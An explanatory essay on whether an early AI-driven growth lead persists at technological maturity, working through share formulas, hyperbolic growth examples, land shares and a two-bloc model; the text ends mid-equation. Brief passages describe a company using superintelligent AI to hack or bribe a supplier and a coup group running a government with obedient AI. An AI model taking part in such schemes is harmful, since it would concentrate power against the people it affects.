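# Do Early Growth Leads Last? Convergence at Technological Maturity

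## What technological maturity means and why growth rates differ from shares

Advanced AI could let one country grow much faster than the rest of the world for some years. Suppose a country automates its laboratories and factories before anyone else, and its economy then doubles every two years while other economies still take thirty. After a decade, its economy is 32 times as large, while the others have grown by about a quarter. Writers on the long-run effects of AI disagree about whether such a lead would be permanent. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing an economy's growth rate with its share, the fraction of world output it produces. A country that grows faster than the others gains share while its growth lead lasts, but whether it keeps that gain depends on what the others do later and on what eventually limits everyone's growth.

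### The end state

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end point of technical progress "technological maturity". His 2013 paper on existential risk defined it as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. His *Deep Utopia* (2024) applies the term to a future in which human labour is obsolete and human nature has become "entirely malleable". *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, defines it more plainly as the hypothetical point at which all major technologies have been invented. In each version, people or their machines have developed nearly every useful technology that physics allows.

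The word "nearly" means that an actor can be mature without finding the last half per cent of efficiency. Maturity describes what an actor can do, not how much it owns, so a mature civilisation could occupy one planet or a million. One country could also reach maturity decades before its neighbour, so "the world reaches maturity" and "everyone reaches maturity" are different events.

These limits are physical. The most basic is that an economy cannot use more energy than its sources supply. A solar panel cannot deliver more energy than the light that falls on it, and even the best heat engine must waste some of its heat. In ordinary computation, erasing a bit of information at a given temperature takes a minimum amount of energy. Nothing travels faster than light, which limits the speed of messages and freight, and therefore the size of anything that has to act as a unit. People disagree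 about how far present technology is from these limits.

### Output, resources and shares

A simple identity keeps the two quantities apart. Write an actor's output as

Y = A × R

where R is the resources the actor holds (energy, matter, territory) and A is the output it gets from each unit of them. The actor's share of world output is then its own A × R divided by the sum of A × R over all actors:

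share of actor i = AᵢRᵢ / (A₁R₁ + A₂R₂ + … + AₙRₙ)

Suppose the leader, the actor with the best technology, has 20 units of resources and gets 10 units of output from each. Everyone else together has 80 units of resources and gets 1 unit of output from each. The leader produces 200 of the world's 280 units of output, or 71%. If technology then improves until every actor gets 50 units of output from each unit of resources, the leader's output rises fivefold, to 1,000. The others' output rises fiftyfold, to 4,000, because their technology had more room to improve. The leader's share of output therefore falls to 20%, the same as its share of resources.

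Output can grow through better technology (A) or more resources (R), and its growth rate is roughly the sum of theirs. Economists call technology non-rival because one country's use of a design does not stop another from using it. Technology also has the same ceiling for everyone, since the laws of physics do not vary by country. Resources are rival, so if one actor holds a stretch of desert or an asteroid, another cannot. The total within reach is finite, but no law of nature fixes how much of it any one actor can hold.

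The identity holds by definition, so A includes everything other than resources that affects output, including technology, institutions, skills, the machines an actor has already built and what it chooses to make. A country that keeps its deserts as nature reserves will have a low A, however much it knows about solar panels. Every A will therefore approach the same value only if actors have the same technology and use it about equally productively, which common physics alone does not guarantee.

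Output at technological maturity can depend on energy and matter even though some rich countries today have few natural resources. Differences in A currently matter far more than differences in R. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models of full automation, put natural resources' share of income below 5%, with no clear rise. But the review also describes how that share could grow. If production needs an input in fixed supply, and machines are a poor substitute for it, then as machines multiply, the fixed input becomes the bottleneck and its share of income climbs towards one. Trammell and Korinek do not expect such a tight constraint in the foreseeable future, since humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. At technological maturity, however, A is at its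 ceiling, so output can grow only through more resources.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether a growth-rate lead lasts depends partly on the kind of growth. Under exponential growth, an economy expands by the same percentage every year, whatever its size, so two economies with the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives the example of the United States and the United Kingdom. If American output is eight times British output today and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. A country gains share only while its growth rate is higher than its rivals'. If one country grows at 12% a year for twenty years while a rival grows at 2%, the ratio of its output to the rival's is multiplied by about 6.5. If the rival later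 grows at 12% for twenty years while the leader grows at 2%, the ratio returns to its original value.

Superexponential growth is different, because the percentage rate itself rises over time. The standard example is hyperbolic growth, in which the rate is proportional to the size of the economy. If the growth rate is kY, for some constant k, then output increases by kY² per unit of time, and solving that equation gives

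Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start. The bigger economy now grows faster because it is bigger. Here is a leader that starts at twice the size of a laggard (any actor behind the leader), with k set so that the two begin with growth of 2% and 1% a year:

| Year | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Leader's growth rate | Laggard's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
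| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2% | 1% | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 4% | 1.3% | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 10% | 1.7% | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 100% | 2% | 98% |

Both economies follow the same growth law, and the leader ends up with nearly all the output. Yet the laggard reaches each level of output fifty years after the leader, including an output of 2, which it reaches in year 50. Its share collapses only because growth speeds up, so that fifty years of growth multiplies output by a larger and larger factor.

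Under the formula, the leader's output becomes infinite in year 50, which is impossible, so some limit must apply before then. The formula also makes each country's growth depend only on its own output, as if countries didn't trade or copy each other. Davidson treats this as a simplification to be relaxed.

### Why automating labour could change the kind of growth

Rich economies have grown roughly exponentially for a long time, so a shift to hyperbolic growth would need a cause. The usual candidate is the automation of labour. Today a country can reinvest its output in more machines but not in more workers, and adding machines without workers to run them brings diminishing returns. In Trammell and Korinek's account, if machines can do all the work, a country can reinvest its output in machines that build more machines, and labour is no longer the bottleneck. With fixed technology, this yields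 exponential growth, probably fast. If technology also improves, so that each machine can build more machines per year than before, growth becomes superexponential. In their illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, state the condition more exactly. In their model, once AI can replace workers, an economy can invest its output in both capital and research. Doubling capital multiplies output by 2 to the power β. Doubling research investment eventually multiplies productivity by 2 to the power of about 0.32, according to the best estimate they cite for the United States. This exponent is below one because new ideas get harder to find. If the two exponents add up to more than one, doubling both investments eventually more than doubles output, and growth is hyperbolic. β therefore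 has to exceed only about 0.68. A common argument for setting β at 1 is that a second copy of every factory would double the goods produced.

Research may speed up a great deal, which would raise A directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), modelled a decade in which AI research effort starts level with human research effort and grows fivefold every year. After allowing for duplicated work and for ideas becoming harder to find, they estimated that productivity would be about fifty times higher by the end of the decade, or more than three hundred years of progress at the recent pace. They concede that waiting for experiments and shortages of laboratory equipment would make the true figure lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a financial loop, in which better AI raises output and the output pays for more computing power,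 which improves the AI again. This loop can run through a whole economy or through the revenue of a single AI company, so the leader need not be a country.

Automation no longer produces superexponential growth if land and other scarce natural resources earn a constant 5% of income, the case Trammell and Korinek consider most reasonable. It still raises the steady growth rate from about one and a half times the rate of technical progress to twenty times that rate. Because this growth is exponential, two automated economies with equally fast technical progress would settle into constant relative sizes, and the larger one would not pull away despite the faster growth.

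Most economists expect AI to speed up growth far less than this. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in each group was 2.5% annual growth in America. When asked to assume that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists still forecast only 3.5% growth by 2050. Their reasons included slow adoption, ageing populations and possible infrastructure shortages. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about how soon it would arrive. The rapid advances since the survey closed may therefore not have changed the forecasts much.

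Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely within ten to fifteen years. Standard theory permits it, they say, but only if several assumptions hold at once, such as automation across the whole economy and continued heavy spending on whatever AI has automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes the difficulty to "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix, and the large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such steps. In other models, partial automation raises growth far more. In one described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may pass 20% a year once AI does 30% of economically useful tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu think there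 is about an even chance that this century will see widespread automation followed by explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year.

The sceptics' case is strongest for the near term. Moll and Imas explicitly leave open what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100, whereas the question of who holds what at technological maturity applies whenever maturity arrives. If the sceptics are right, a leader would pull away later and more gradually than the hyperbolic curve suggests, but the formula for shares would be the same.

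### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom (2014) says that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Military superiority is the obvious route to such an advantage. Davidson's essay explores another, in which a country outgrows everyone else without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm. The definition concerns what an actor could do at a given moment, so it does not correspond to any particular share of output. An actor could also have the advantage for a few years, decline to use it and then lose it.

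There are three main positions on whether an early lead lasts. The first is that leads fade, because once laggards have the same technology as the leader, A cancels out of the share formula and each actor's share of output returns to its share of resources. The second is that leads widen, because the larger economy keeps growing faster and comes to produce almost everything before the others can catch up. The third is that a leader can make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet owns, above all in space, during the window of years when it is far ahead.

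## The case that leads fade when everyone reaches the same frontier

The argument that leads fade starts from the formula for shares. Once every actor's A has reached the same ceiling, A cancels and leaves

share of actor i = Rᵢ / (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)

The result does not depend on when an actor reached the ceiling or how fast it grew along the way. A country that reaches the ceiling a century after everyone else with 30% of the world's resources will produce 30% of the world's output.

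Davidson makes this argument in his essay for Forethought. He imagines that the United States has pulled far ahead on technology and produces 90% of world output. If it claims no new resources, he writes, it will "eventually hit the ultimate limits on technology and stop growing". Other countries then catch up, and the American lead in output proves temporary. Davidson spends only a few sentences on this because he is mainly interested in what happens if the leader does claim new resources while it is ahead.

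People who think leads fade can accept that the leader grows faster than everyone else for decades, comes to produce nearly everything, and shares none of its discoveries. Their argument requires only that the leader's technology eventually stops improving and that the laggards' technology keeps improving until it reaches the same level. Faster growth brings the leader to this ceiling sooner. If the ceiling is about 1,000 times the present level, technology needs ten doublings to reach it, which would take three centuries at one doubling every thirty years and a decade at one doubling a year.

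### A constant lag and a changing gap

The lag is a length of time, and the same lag can go with a small gap in technology or an enormous one. Suppose a laggard reaches every level of technology exactly one year after the leader. Its technology today is then what the leader had a year ago, and the ratio between the two is

A(t) / A(t − lag)

This ratio is the factor by which the leader has improved over the past year. If the leader's technology doubles every D years, the ratio is 2 to the power of lag/D. The table shows the results for a one-year lag, and what they would mean for a leader that holds 40% of the world's resources.

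| Leader's technology doubles every | Leader's technology ÷ laggard's | Leader's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.02 | 41% |
| year | 2 | 57% |
| month | 4,096 | 99.96% |
| (growth has stopped) | 1 | 40% |

The laggard is one year behind in the first three rows. Under monthly doubling, it has 1/4,096 of the leader's technology, because a year contains twelve doublings. When the leader runs out of improvements, the laggard closes the whole gap one year later. A lagging government that watched only this ratio would see its position collapse and then recover, even though it stayed exactly one year behind until the leader stopped improving.

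The ratio also cannot exceed the room for improvement. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the leader's level at the start of its sprint, the leader will reach it after about ten monthly doublings and stop growing before the year is out. To get 4,096 times ahead, a leader needs a ceiling at least 4,096 times the laggard's level. Whether a laggard could stay only a year behind during such a sprint depends on how quickly it can copy the leader.

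### A worked example with no copying

Laggards can catch up even if they never copy anything. Suppose two economies don't trade or exchange technology, and both follow the hyperbolic law, with a growth rate of k times output. The leader starts with an output of 2 and the laggard with an output of 1. If k is 0.05 a year, the leader initially grows at 10% a year and the laggard at 5%. At the technological ceiling, the leader's territory can support an output of 400, and the laggard's larger territory can support 600. Each economy follows the hyperbolic law until it reaches its cap, then stops growing.

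To find when an economy reaches its cap C, set the hyperbolic formula equal to C and solve for t:

t = (1/k) × (1/Y₀ − 1/C)

For the leader, this gives 20 × (1/2 − 1/400), or 9.95 years. For the laggard, it gives 20 × (1 − 1/600), or 19.97 years. In between, the shares move like this:

| Year | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
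| 8.75 | 16 | 1.78 | 90% |
| 9.95 | 400 | 1.99 | 99.5% |
| 15 | 400 | 4 | 99% |
| 19 | 400 | 20 | 95% |
| 19.55 | 400 | 44 | 90% |
| 19.95 | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| 19.97 | 400 | 600 | 40% |

The leader produces more than 90% of output for nearly eleven years. In year 15, the laggard is growing at 20% a year, faster than any large economy today, but produces only a hundredth as much as the leader. The leader's share then drops from 90% to 40% in about five months.

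The leader's share of total output ends well below its initial 67%. At first the leader produced three times as much per unit of territory as the laggard, which more than made up for its smaller territory, but that advantage disappears once both reach the ceiling.

The reversal is sudden because, under the growth law, the laggard's last doubling takes twelve days. In his Forethought essay, Davidson treats doubling times of "mere weeks" as plausible near the limit of technology, so anyone who relies on his growth law to show that leads widen has to accept similarly short doubling times for the laggard. But a real economy would probably slow down as it used up the last improvements and free land. Both actors would then approach their caps gradually, and the reversal would take longer.

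If the two caps are equal, the cap drops out when one subtracts the leader's arrival time from the laggard's. Writing L₀ and F₀ for the starting outputs of leader and laggard,

interval between arrivals = (1/k) × (1/F₀ − 1/L₀)

With the numbers above, this interval is ten years, plus six days because the caps are unequal. It would still be ten years if both caps were a million times higher. Higher caps raise the leader's peak share, because the leader grows further while the laggard's output is still about 2. But they barely prolong the leader's dominance, because hyperbolic growth is so fast near the end that even an enormous amount of extra growth takes almost no time. However high the caps, the leader's share stays above 90% for no more than eleven and a quarter years.

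A bigger head start also prolongs the interval only up to a limit. The laggard's path depends only on its own output, so it reaches the frontier in about year 20 whether the leader's output started at 2 or at 200.

In the decade in between, the leader produces about 4,000 units of output, while the laggard produces little more than 100. But the laggard then out-produces the leader by 200 units a year, so after about twenty years at those levels, it has caught up in total output since the start. If the mature shares last for thousands of years, the leader's decade makes little difference to the total.

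### What countries hold today

If resources decide the final shares, then present shares of output may be a poor guide to them. Land is the resource that is easiest to compare across countries, and its distribution looks very different from the distribution of output:

| Country | Share of world GDP, 2025 | Share of world land outside Antarctica | GDP share ÷ land share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 6.8% | 3.8 |
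| China | 16.5% | 6.9% | 2.4 |
| Russia | 2.2% | 12.2% | 0.18 |
| Singapore | 0.5% | 0.0005% | over 900 |

The GDP shares use a world total of $118.4 trillion, from the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product* puts U.S. GDP at $30.8 trillion, and the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for Singapore* (2026) puts Singapore's at $604 billion. The shares are based on market exchange rates, and other measures would change them. For example, the accountancy body ICAEW puts China's share of the world economy at 17% at market exchange rates but 20% after adjusting for the cost of living.

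If a country's maximum output were proportional to its land, and every country reached that ceiling with its present borders, America's share of world output would fall from 26% to about 7%. Davidson's imagined America, which starts with 90%, would fall to the same share. The United States would produce about as much as Canada, whose economy is now about a thirteenth as large. Russia's share would rise more than fivefold, and Singapore's would fall almost to zero.

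Land area is only a rough proxy for energy and materials, so those figures are not forecasts. A square kilometre of the Sahara receives more than twice as much sunlight in a year as one in northern Siberia, so if energy came from the Sun, Russia's share of it would be smaller than its share of land. Copper, lithium and uranium are concentrated in particular places, so a country's share of them has little to do with its area.

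The land figures also exclude inland waters, continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, the waters where a coastal state controls fishing and mining (Our World in Data, *Land area in square kilometres*, 2026, reproducing data from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization). France's zone, most of it around overseas territories, is more than ten times as large as France itself. A mature economy could put solar panels on the water and mine the seabed.

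A country may not receive all the income from resources within its borders, because a foreign company may own the mine. Some of what an economy uses also belongs to no country. The Earth can shed only so much extra heat before it warms dangerously, and a leader that arrived early could use up much of that capacity before anyone else needed it. A leader could also claim resources in space while it was still ahead. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so those resources could make every number in the table irrelevant.

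### What the argument assumes

The argument rests on five assumptions, some more secure than others: technology has a common ceiling, laggards keep their resources, laggards keep growing or copying, no minimum scale shuts them out, and physical resources limit output at maturity.

The safest of these assumptions is that technology has a ceiling. Some fields are already fairly close to it. Good commercial solar panels convert between a fifth and a quarter of the light that falls on them, so no future panel can be more than about five times as efficient. Other fields, such as computing, have far more room to improve. But weak institutions or missing skills could keep a country below the ceiling, as the gaps between countries today suggest. In a chart in Davidson's Forethought essay, output per person in 2022 is about $52,000 in the United States, $47,000 in Japan and South Korea, and $7,000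 in India, although Indian engineers can read the same textbooks as American ones.

Small differences in final output per unit of territory would weaken the argument only a little. In the worked example, if the laggard stopped at 80% of the leader's level, the leader would finish with 45% of world output instead of 40%. If the laggard stopped at 10%, the leader would finish with 87%. Much therefore depends on why poor countries are poor. AI could supply missing skills fairly directly, since a country could import or copy the software. It is harder to see how AI would fix a government that confiscates whatever its citizens build.

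The assumption that laggards keep their resources is much weaker. For about ten years in the example, one actor has up to 200 times the output of the other, and the argument depends on the leader leaving its neighbour's territory alone. Davidson deliberately sets military action aside, which is reasonable in an essay about economics, but a laggard that loses its territory in those years has no resources left to catch up with.

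The laggard might also lose its territory without force, by selling it. In year 10 it gets about 2 units of output a year from territory that would yield 600 with the leader's technology. The leader could offer 20 units a year for the use of all of it, ten times the laggard's whole income, and still keep 580. Both sides would be better off that year. A ten-year lease would return the territory by the time the laggard could use it well, but an outright sale at that price would make the leader's advantage permanent without any threat or broken rule. A patient government that understood the growth law would ask for far more or refuse, but a government in debt might accept, as might thousands of separate landowners, each offered many times their present income. Davidson raises a related possibility in the Forethought essay, that American companies might gradually buy most of the world's physical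 capital.

Laggards also have to keep improving. The worked example shows that they can do so without copying, but it assumes the laggard can make everything it needs at home, which no real country can. Davidson gives the example of semiconductors, whose supply chain runs through so many countries that none could make them alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. He supposes, for illustration, that a sudden end to trade between America and everyone else cuts output threefold on all sides. In the worked example, dividing both starting outputs by three moves the leader's arrival from year 10 to about year 30 and the laggard's from year 20 to about year 60, so the gap between them grows from ten years to about thirty. This overstates the damage, because Davidson has a short-lived loss in mind and a country that has lost its suppliers still has its engineers. But it shows that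 a leader can lengthen its window by cutting others off, even if doing so badly damages its own economy.

The wait would be far longer if the laggard never automated its economy. At a steady 2% a year, it would need about 320 years to grow from 1 to 600. The lead would still fade in the end, but most present states are younger than that. The claim that leads fade "eventually" is therefore weak without a rough estimate of how long the laggards will take to catch up.

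A minimum scale could keep some laggards from ever reaching the frontier. An advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, more than the yearly output of many countries, and future industries may need even larger plants. Suppose the laggard in the example cannot grow beyond an output of 5 without a factory that costs 10. It then stays at 5 however large its territory, unless someone sells it the factory's products or lends it the money. Small countries have long solved this problem through trade and alliances, and several laggards could pool their resources. Using a technology also takes fewer resources than discovering it, so a country too small to run the experiments may still be able to apply the results. Scale is hardly an obstacle for a country the size of Russia, but independent maturity may be impossible for Singapore, which has 735 square kilometres of land.

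The remaining assumption is that output at maturity depends on physical resources. Present economies give little evidence for this, as Singapore's row in the table shows, but at maturity an actor can no longer make up for a lack of land and energy with better technology. Output must also rise roughly in proportion to resources, so that an actor with twice the energy produces about twice as much. That seems reasonable for an actor that can build a second copy of everything it already has. The more serious doubt is whether an economy's output is a physical quantity at all.

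### Whether value can grow without limit

GDP adds up what people pay for things, and the price of a thing depends on more than how much material it contains. A better novel uses no more paper than a worse one, and a new medicine may contain the same elements as the old one in a different arrangement. If people can keep finding more valuable arrangements forever, the value of output can grow without limit even though energy and matter are limited. A leader that was better at finding them might then stay ahead permanently.

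One reply from physics is that a finite region with finite energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states. If people's tastes are fixed, one of those states must be the best, so value has a maximum. This is correct but does not help much, because there are so many possible states that the search for the best one could outlast the Sun. A maximum that nobody reaches in that time will not bring anyone's share of value back to their share of resources.

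A better reply is that endless growth preserves a large lead only if it is also fast. A more valuable arrangement of the same materials is a design, and laggards can copy a design or discover it independently. If they always stay behind, the formula for a constant lag applies again. Suppose physical growth has stopped, but the value of output per unit of resources rises by 2% a year forever, and the laggard trails by ten years. The leader's output per unit of resources is then 1.02 to the power of 10, or 1.22 times the laggard's. In the worked example, the leader would permanently hold 45% of output, against 40% if value stopped growing too. To stay above 90%, it would need an advantage of 13.5 to 1, so value would have to grow by about 30% a year forever, with no additional energy or materials.

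Energy prices would also constrain such growth. Even at 2% a year, a thousand years of growth would multiply the value of output by about 400 million. If the energy supply stayed constant over that time, energy would still be a substantial expense. If it were a negligible part of spending, one moderately rich person could buy the world's entire supply and leave everyone else with nothing to run their computers on. Others would bid against that buyer, raising the price until energy was a substantial expense again. Trammell and Korinek describe this bottleneck for inputs in fixed supply. The income would go to whoever owned the energy, so a laggard with large energy resources could claim a large part of world income even if the leader made more advanced products.

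The objection holds for goods that nobody else can supply. Even a perfect copy of Venice would not be the original, and some people will pay to hear a particular person perform however well a machine can play. Status is similar, since only a few people can live at the most admired address. If the world spent a fifth of its income on things that only the leader could provide, and the rest were divided in proportion to resources, a leader with 40% of the resources would receive 52% of world income. It could keep that position indefinitely and use the extra income to buy energy from the laggards. But a large early growth lead does not by itself create goods of this kind, and they may already belong to others, as Venice belongs to Italy.

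## The case that an early lead keeps widening

A leader may keep widening its lead, perhaps for decades, until it reaches the common ceiling on technology. In his Forethought essay, Davidson asks whether one country could grow until it produced more than all the others combined, and eventually almost all of the world's output. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses a mathematical model of two rival blocs to work out when an early lead in AI shrinks and when it widens.

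### How a lead in time becomes a lead in size

Davidson's argument depends on a constant time lag producing a growing gap when growth speeds up. In a note to the Forethought essay, he imagines a leader whose economy is 50% larger than the laggard's, which puts it fourteen years ahead at today's growth of about 3% a year. Once output doubles every two years, a fourteen-year lead spans seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the laggard's and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

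### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

In the hyperbolic formula, a country's growth depends only on its own output. Countries that trade also grow by using each other's machines, materials and ideas, so the formula fits a trading bloc better than a single country. America produces about a quarter of world output. If it grew alone while everyone else kept trading, it would face a bloc three times its size, and its share of world output would fall towards zero. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output.

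Davidson doubts that a country with a quarter of world output could bargain for more than half. If the talks failed, the others could carry on without it, so it has little to threaten them with. An obvious fair deal would split the gains from trade so that every country's share of output stayed the same. And a century of trade has not given America a majority. A country that already has more than half is in a much stronger position, because it could refuse a deal and still outgrow the others.

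A lead in AI might be enough on its own to raise a country's share of world output above half. Davidson bases this on Britain, whose share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, according to a note in the Forethought essay. America now produces one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. If that ratio also grew eightfold, it would be 8 to 3, giving America about 72% of the total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. Britain's example is weak evidence that any country will pass half, because its rise took four centuries and left it with less than a tenth of world output. By Davidson's count, America and its allies together already produce more than half.

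How close any country is to half depends on the measure. Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026), which uses figures from the International Monetary Fund, puts America $11.2 trillion ahead of China at market exchange rates. Adjusted for price differences, China is $11.7 trillion ahead. Neither measure quite suits the argument, because GDP includes services such as haircuts that don't help anyone build more robots. In a discussion below the Forethought essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests weighting output by its usefulness for future growth. On that measure, a country with many factories might pass half well before its GDP did.

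A bloc with a bare majority of output would also pull away slowly. For two blocs that follow the same hyperbolic growth law and exchange nothing, the table shows the factor by which the leading bloc's output must grow before it produces 90% or 99% of the total.

| Leading bloc's initial share of output | Growth needed to reach 90% | Growth needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 196-fold | 2,401-fold |
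| 60% | 16-fold | 196-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 49-fold |

The ceiling therefore limits how far a lead can widen. If technology and resources allowed only hundredfold growth, a bloc that started with 51% of world output would peak at 84% before the others began to catch up, while one that started with 75% would pass 99%.

### The cost of cutting others off

No country makes everything its economy needs, so a leader that stopped trading would damage itself. Davidson replies that a leader with a majority of output could still keep it. If a break in trade cut output to a third on both sides, the leader's share would stay the same and it could still outgrow the others. The leader could also reduce trade gradually, so that its growth slowed for a while but its output never fell, which Davidson finds especially plausible. Or it could use the threat of a break to get a trade deal that let it keep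 pulling ahead.

Davidson adds that an economy whose output was doubling every year or every week would soon make up the loss. Under the hyperbolic law, an economy growing at a rate g when the break comes takes 2/g to regain its former size after a threefold fall. That is twenty years at 10% annual growth, two years at 100%, and about three weeks if the economy was growing fast enough to double every week. A leader therefore has a reason to delay the break until growth is very fast, although waiting gives the others more time to copy its technology and prepare.

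The two sides may not lose equally. If the break cut the leader's output to a third and everyone else's to half, the leader would need 60% of world output beforehand to have half afterwards. This gives bargaining power to anyone whose products are hard to replace. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. He expects a leading AI company would find it much more efficient to work with ASML than to reinvent its machines. But ASML could demand a large part of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the laggard instead.

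Kokotajlo thinks a company with superintelligent AI could get around this. It could buy ASML, bribe its employees to leave, pay its suppliers to switch sides, or hack its computers to steal its data. Some of these methods go beyond the peaceful growth Davidson set out to examine.

### Whether the winners would split again

Davidson also considers whether success would set a dangerous precedent. If a hundred people each controlled an equal share of output, fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other forty-nine. Twenty-six of the fifty-one could then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that the first bloc never form.

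Davidson sees several reasons this fear might not stop them. Some people would take the risk, as those who stage coups do. Members of a bloc might share an ideology, such as democracy, and doubt that any faction could unite around a different one. AI might let members make promises they could not break. And if the leader is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the points about ideology and government the most convincing.

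The fear of a second split may not protect everyone, even if the hundred people share no ideology and trust nobody. Two people with equal shares are safe from each other, because neither has a majority. Three are not, because two of them can outgrow the third. Four are safe, because leaving anyone out would take a majority of three, which would itself split, so a cautious person would not join it. By the same reasoning, groups of eight, sixteen, thirty-two and sixty-four are safe. Sixty-four of the hundred could therefore outgrow the other thirty-six without fearing one another afterwards. Real countries have unequal shares that change over time, so no actual bloc could rely on this arithmetic, but foresight may still only lead the winners to choose a larger coalition.

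### What the leader would have to do

Davidson takes diffusion, the spread of technology to those who did not develop it, more seriously than the other objections. Kokotajlo argues that human engineers would copy too slowly to keep up with a leader run by AI. Davidson tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether America, or a bloc led by it, would ever produce more than 90% of world output.

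Much of that effort would go into restraining the leader's own companies. An American firm that sells advanced robots to a German firm makes both richer, but it also gives other German engineers a chance to learn how the robots work. Neither firm has to take that into account when making the deal. The American government could, in principle, allow only sales whose price included a payment for the lost secrets. But Davidson thinks this would take remarkable coordination, and that many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies and making everyone poorer.

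He considers two kinds of actor that might try. A small group that seized power in a coup could use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, and could then block any sale it wanted to. He thinks it more likely that America and its allies would extend their current export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc.

Governments have begun to form blocs around AI, though for less ambitious purposes. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper on whether AI could separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did, describes an American-led partnership called Pax Silica. Its members, which include Japan and Qatar, cooperate on AI supply chains. The paper mostly leaves aside AI that could do everything a person can, the case that interests Davidson.

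A government that blocks profitable sales makes its country poorer in the short run. Davidson suggests that the country might still end up richer if world output levels off and the country has a larger share of it. But elsewhere he says that a leader that claims no new resources will lose its lead once growth stops. In that case, the sacrifice gives the country only some years of dominance and whatever it acquires during them.

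A single company would be easier to coordinate than a country, but it would start with far less capital. Davidson imagines one that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of factories and equipment, and nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would own $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled once a year, the pace Davidson originally expected soon after AI could do all human work, it would own about $1.7 trillion. Davidson calls success plausible but unlikely, though he later raised his estimate because AI might improve a great deal before the company started to build.

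### A model of two blocs

Davidson's growth formula has one variable, total output, whereas Sytsma separates several sources of advantage and examines how they strengthen one another. In Sytsma's terms, a leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback widens its lead until the laggard cannot feasibly restore the balance "on relevant strategic timescales".

The term "decisive economic advantage" echoes Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" but refers to whether the gap between a leader and its rival is widening. A leader only 10% richer than its rival may have a decisive economic advantage if the gap is growing, while one ten times as rich does not if the gap is closing. Sytsma adds that a leader with this advantage may be unable to coerce anyone, and that the advantage need not last forever.

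In the model, AI can do any work that people can do. Three variables describe the gaps between the leader and the laggard:

- x is the gap in the quality of technology, including AI.
- z is the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each bloc uses AI across its economy.
- h is the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and power supplies.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader is about twice as far along, and 4.6 means it is about a hundred times as far along. The gap in income per person is y, which equals x + z if investment responds quickly to higher productivity and hardware is plentiful.

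Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

change in x = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which widens the gaps for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. Each λ determines how a gap changes when nothing else affects it. A negative λ closes the gap, because the laggard copies the leader or builds up its own industry. For example, a λx of −0.14 halves a technology gap every five years. A positive λx widens the gap, because better AI helps researchers, or AI itself, produce still better AI. This is the model's version of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself by doing AI research.

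The other terms connect the gaps. β measures learning by doing, in which a bloc that uses more AI collects more data and experience to improve it. ρ measures how strongly better technology leads to wider use, and μ measures how strongly higher income leads to more hardware. τ slows deployment when it gets ahead of hardware. The min(z, h) term means that a bloc learns only from AI it has the hardware to run.

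### Widening without an intelligence explosion

A lead can widen even if technology and deployment gaps would each close when left alone. When hardware is plentiful and both λx and λz are negative, this happens if

βρ > λxλz

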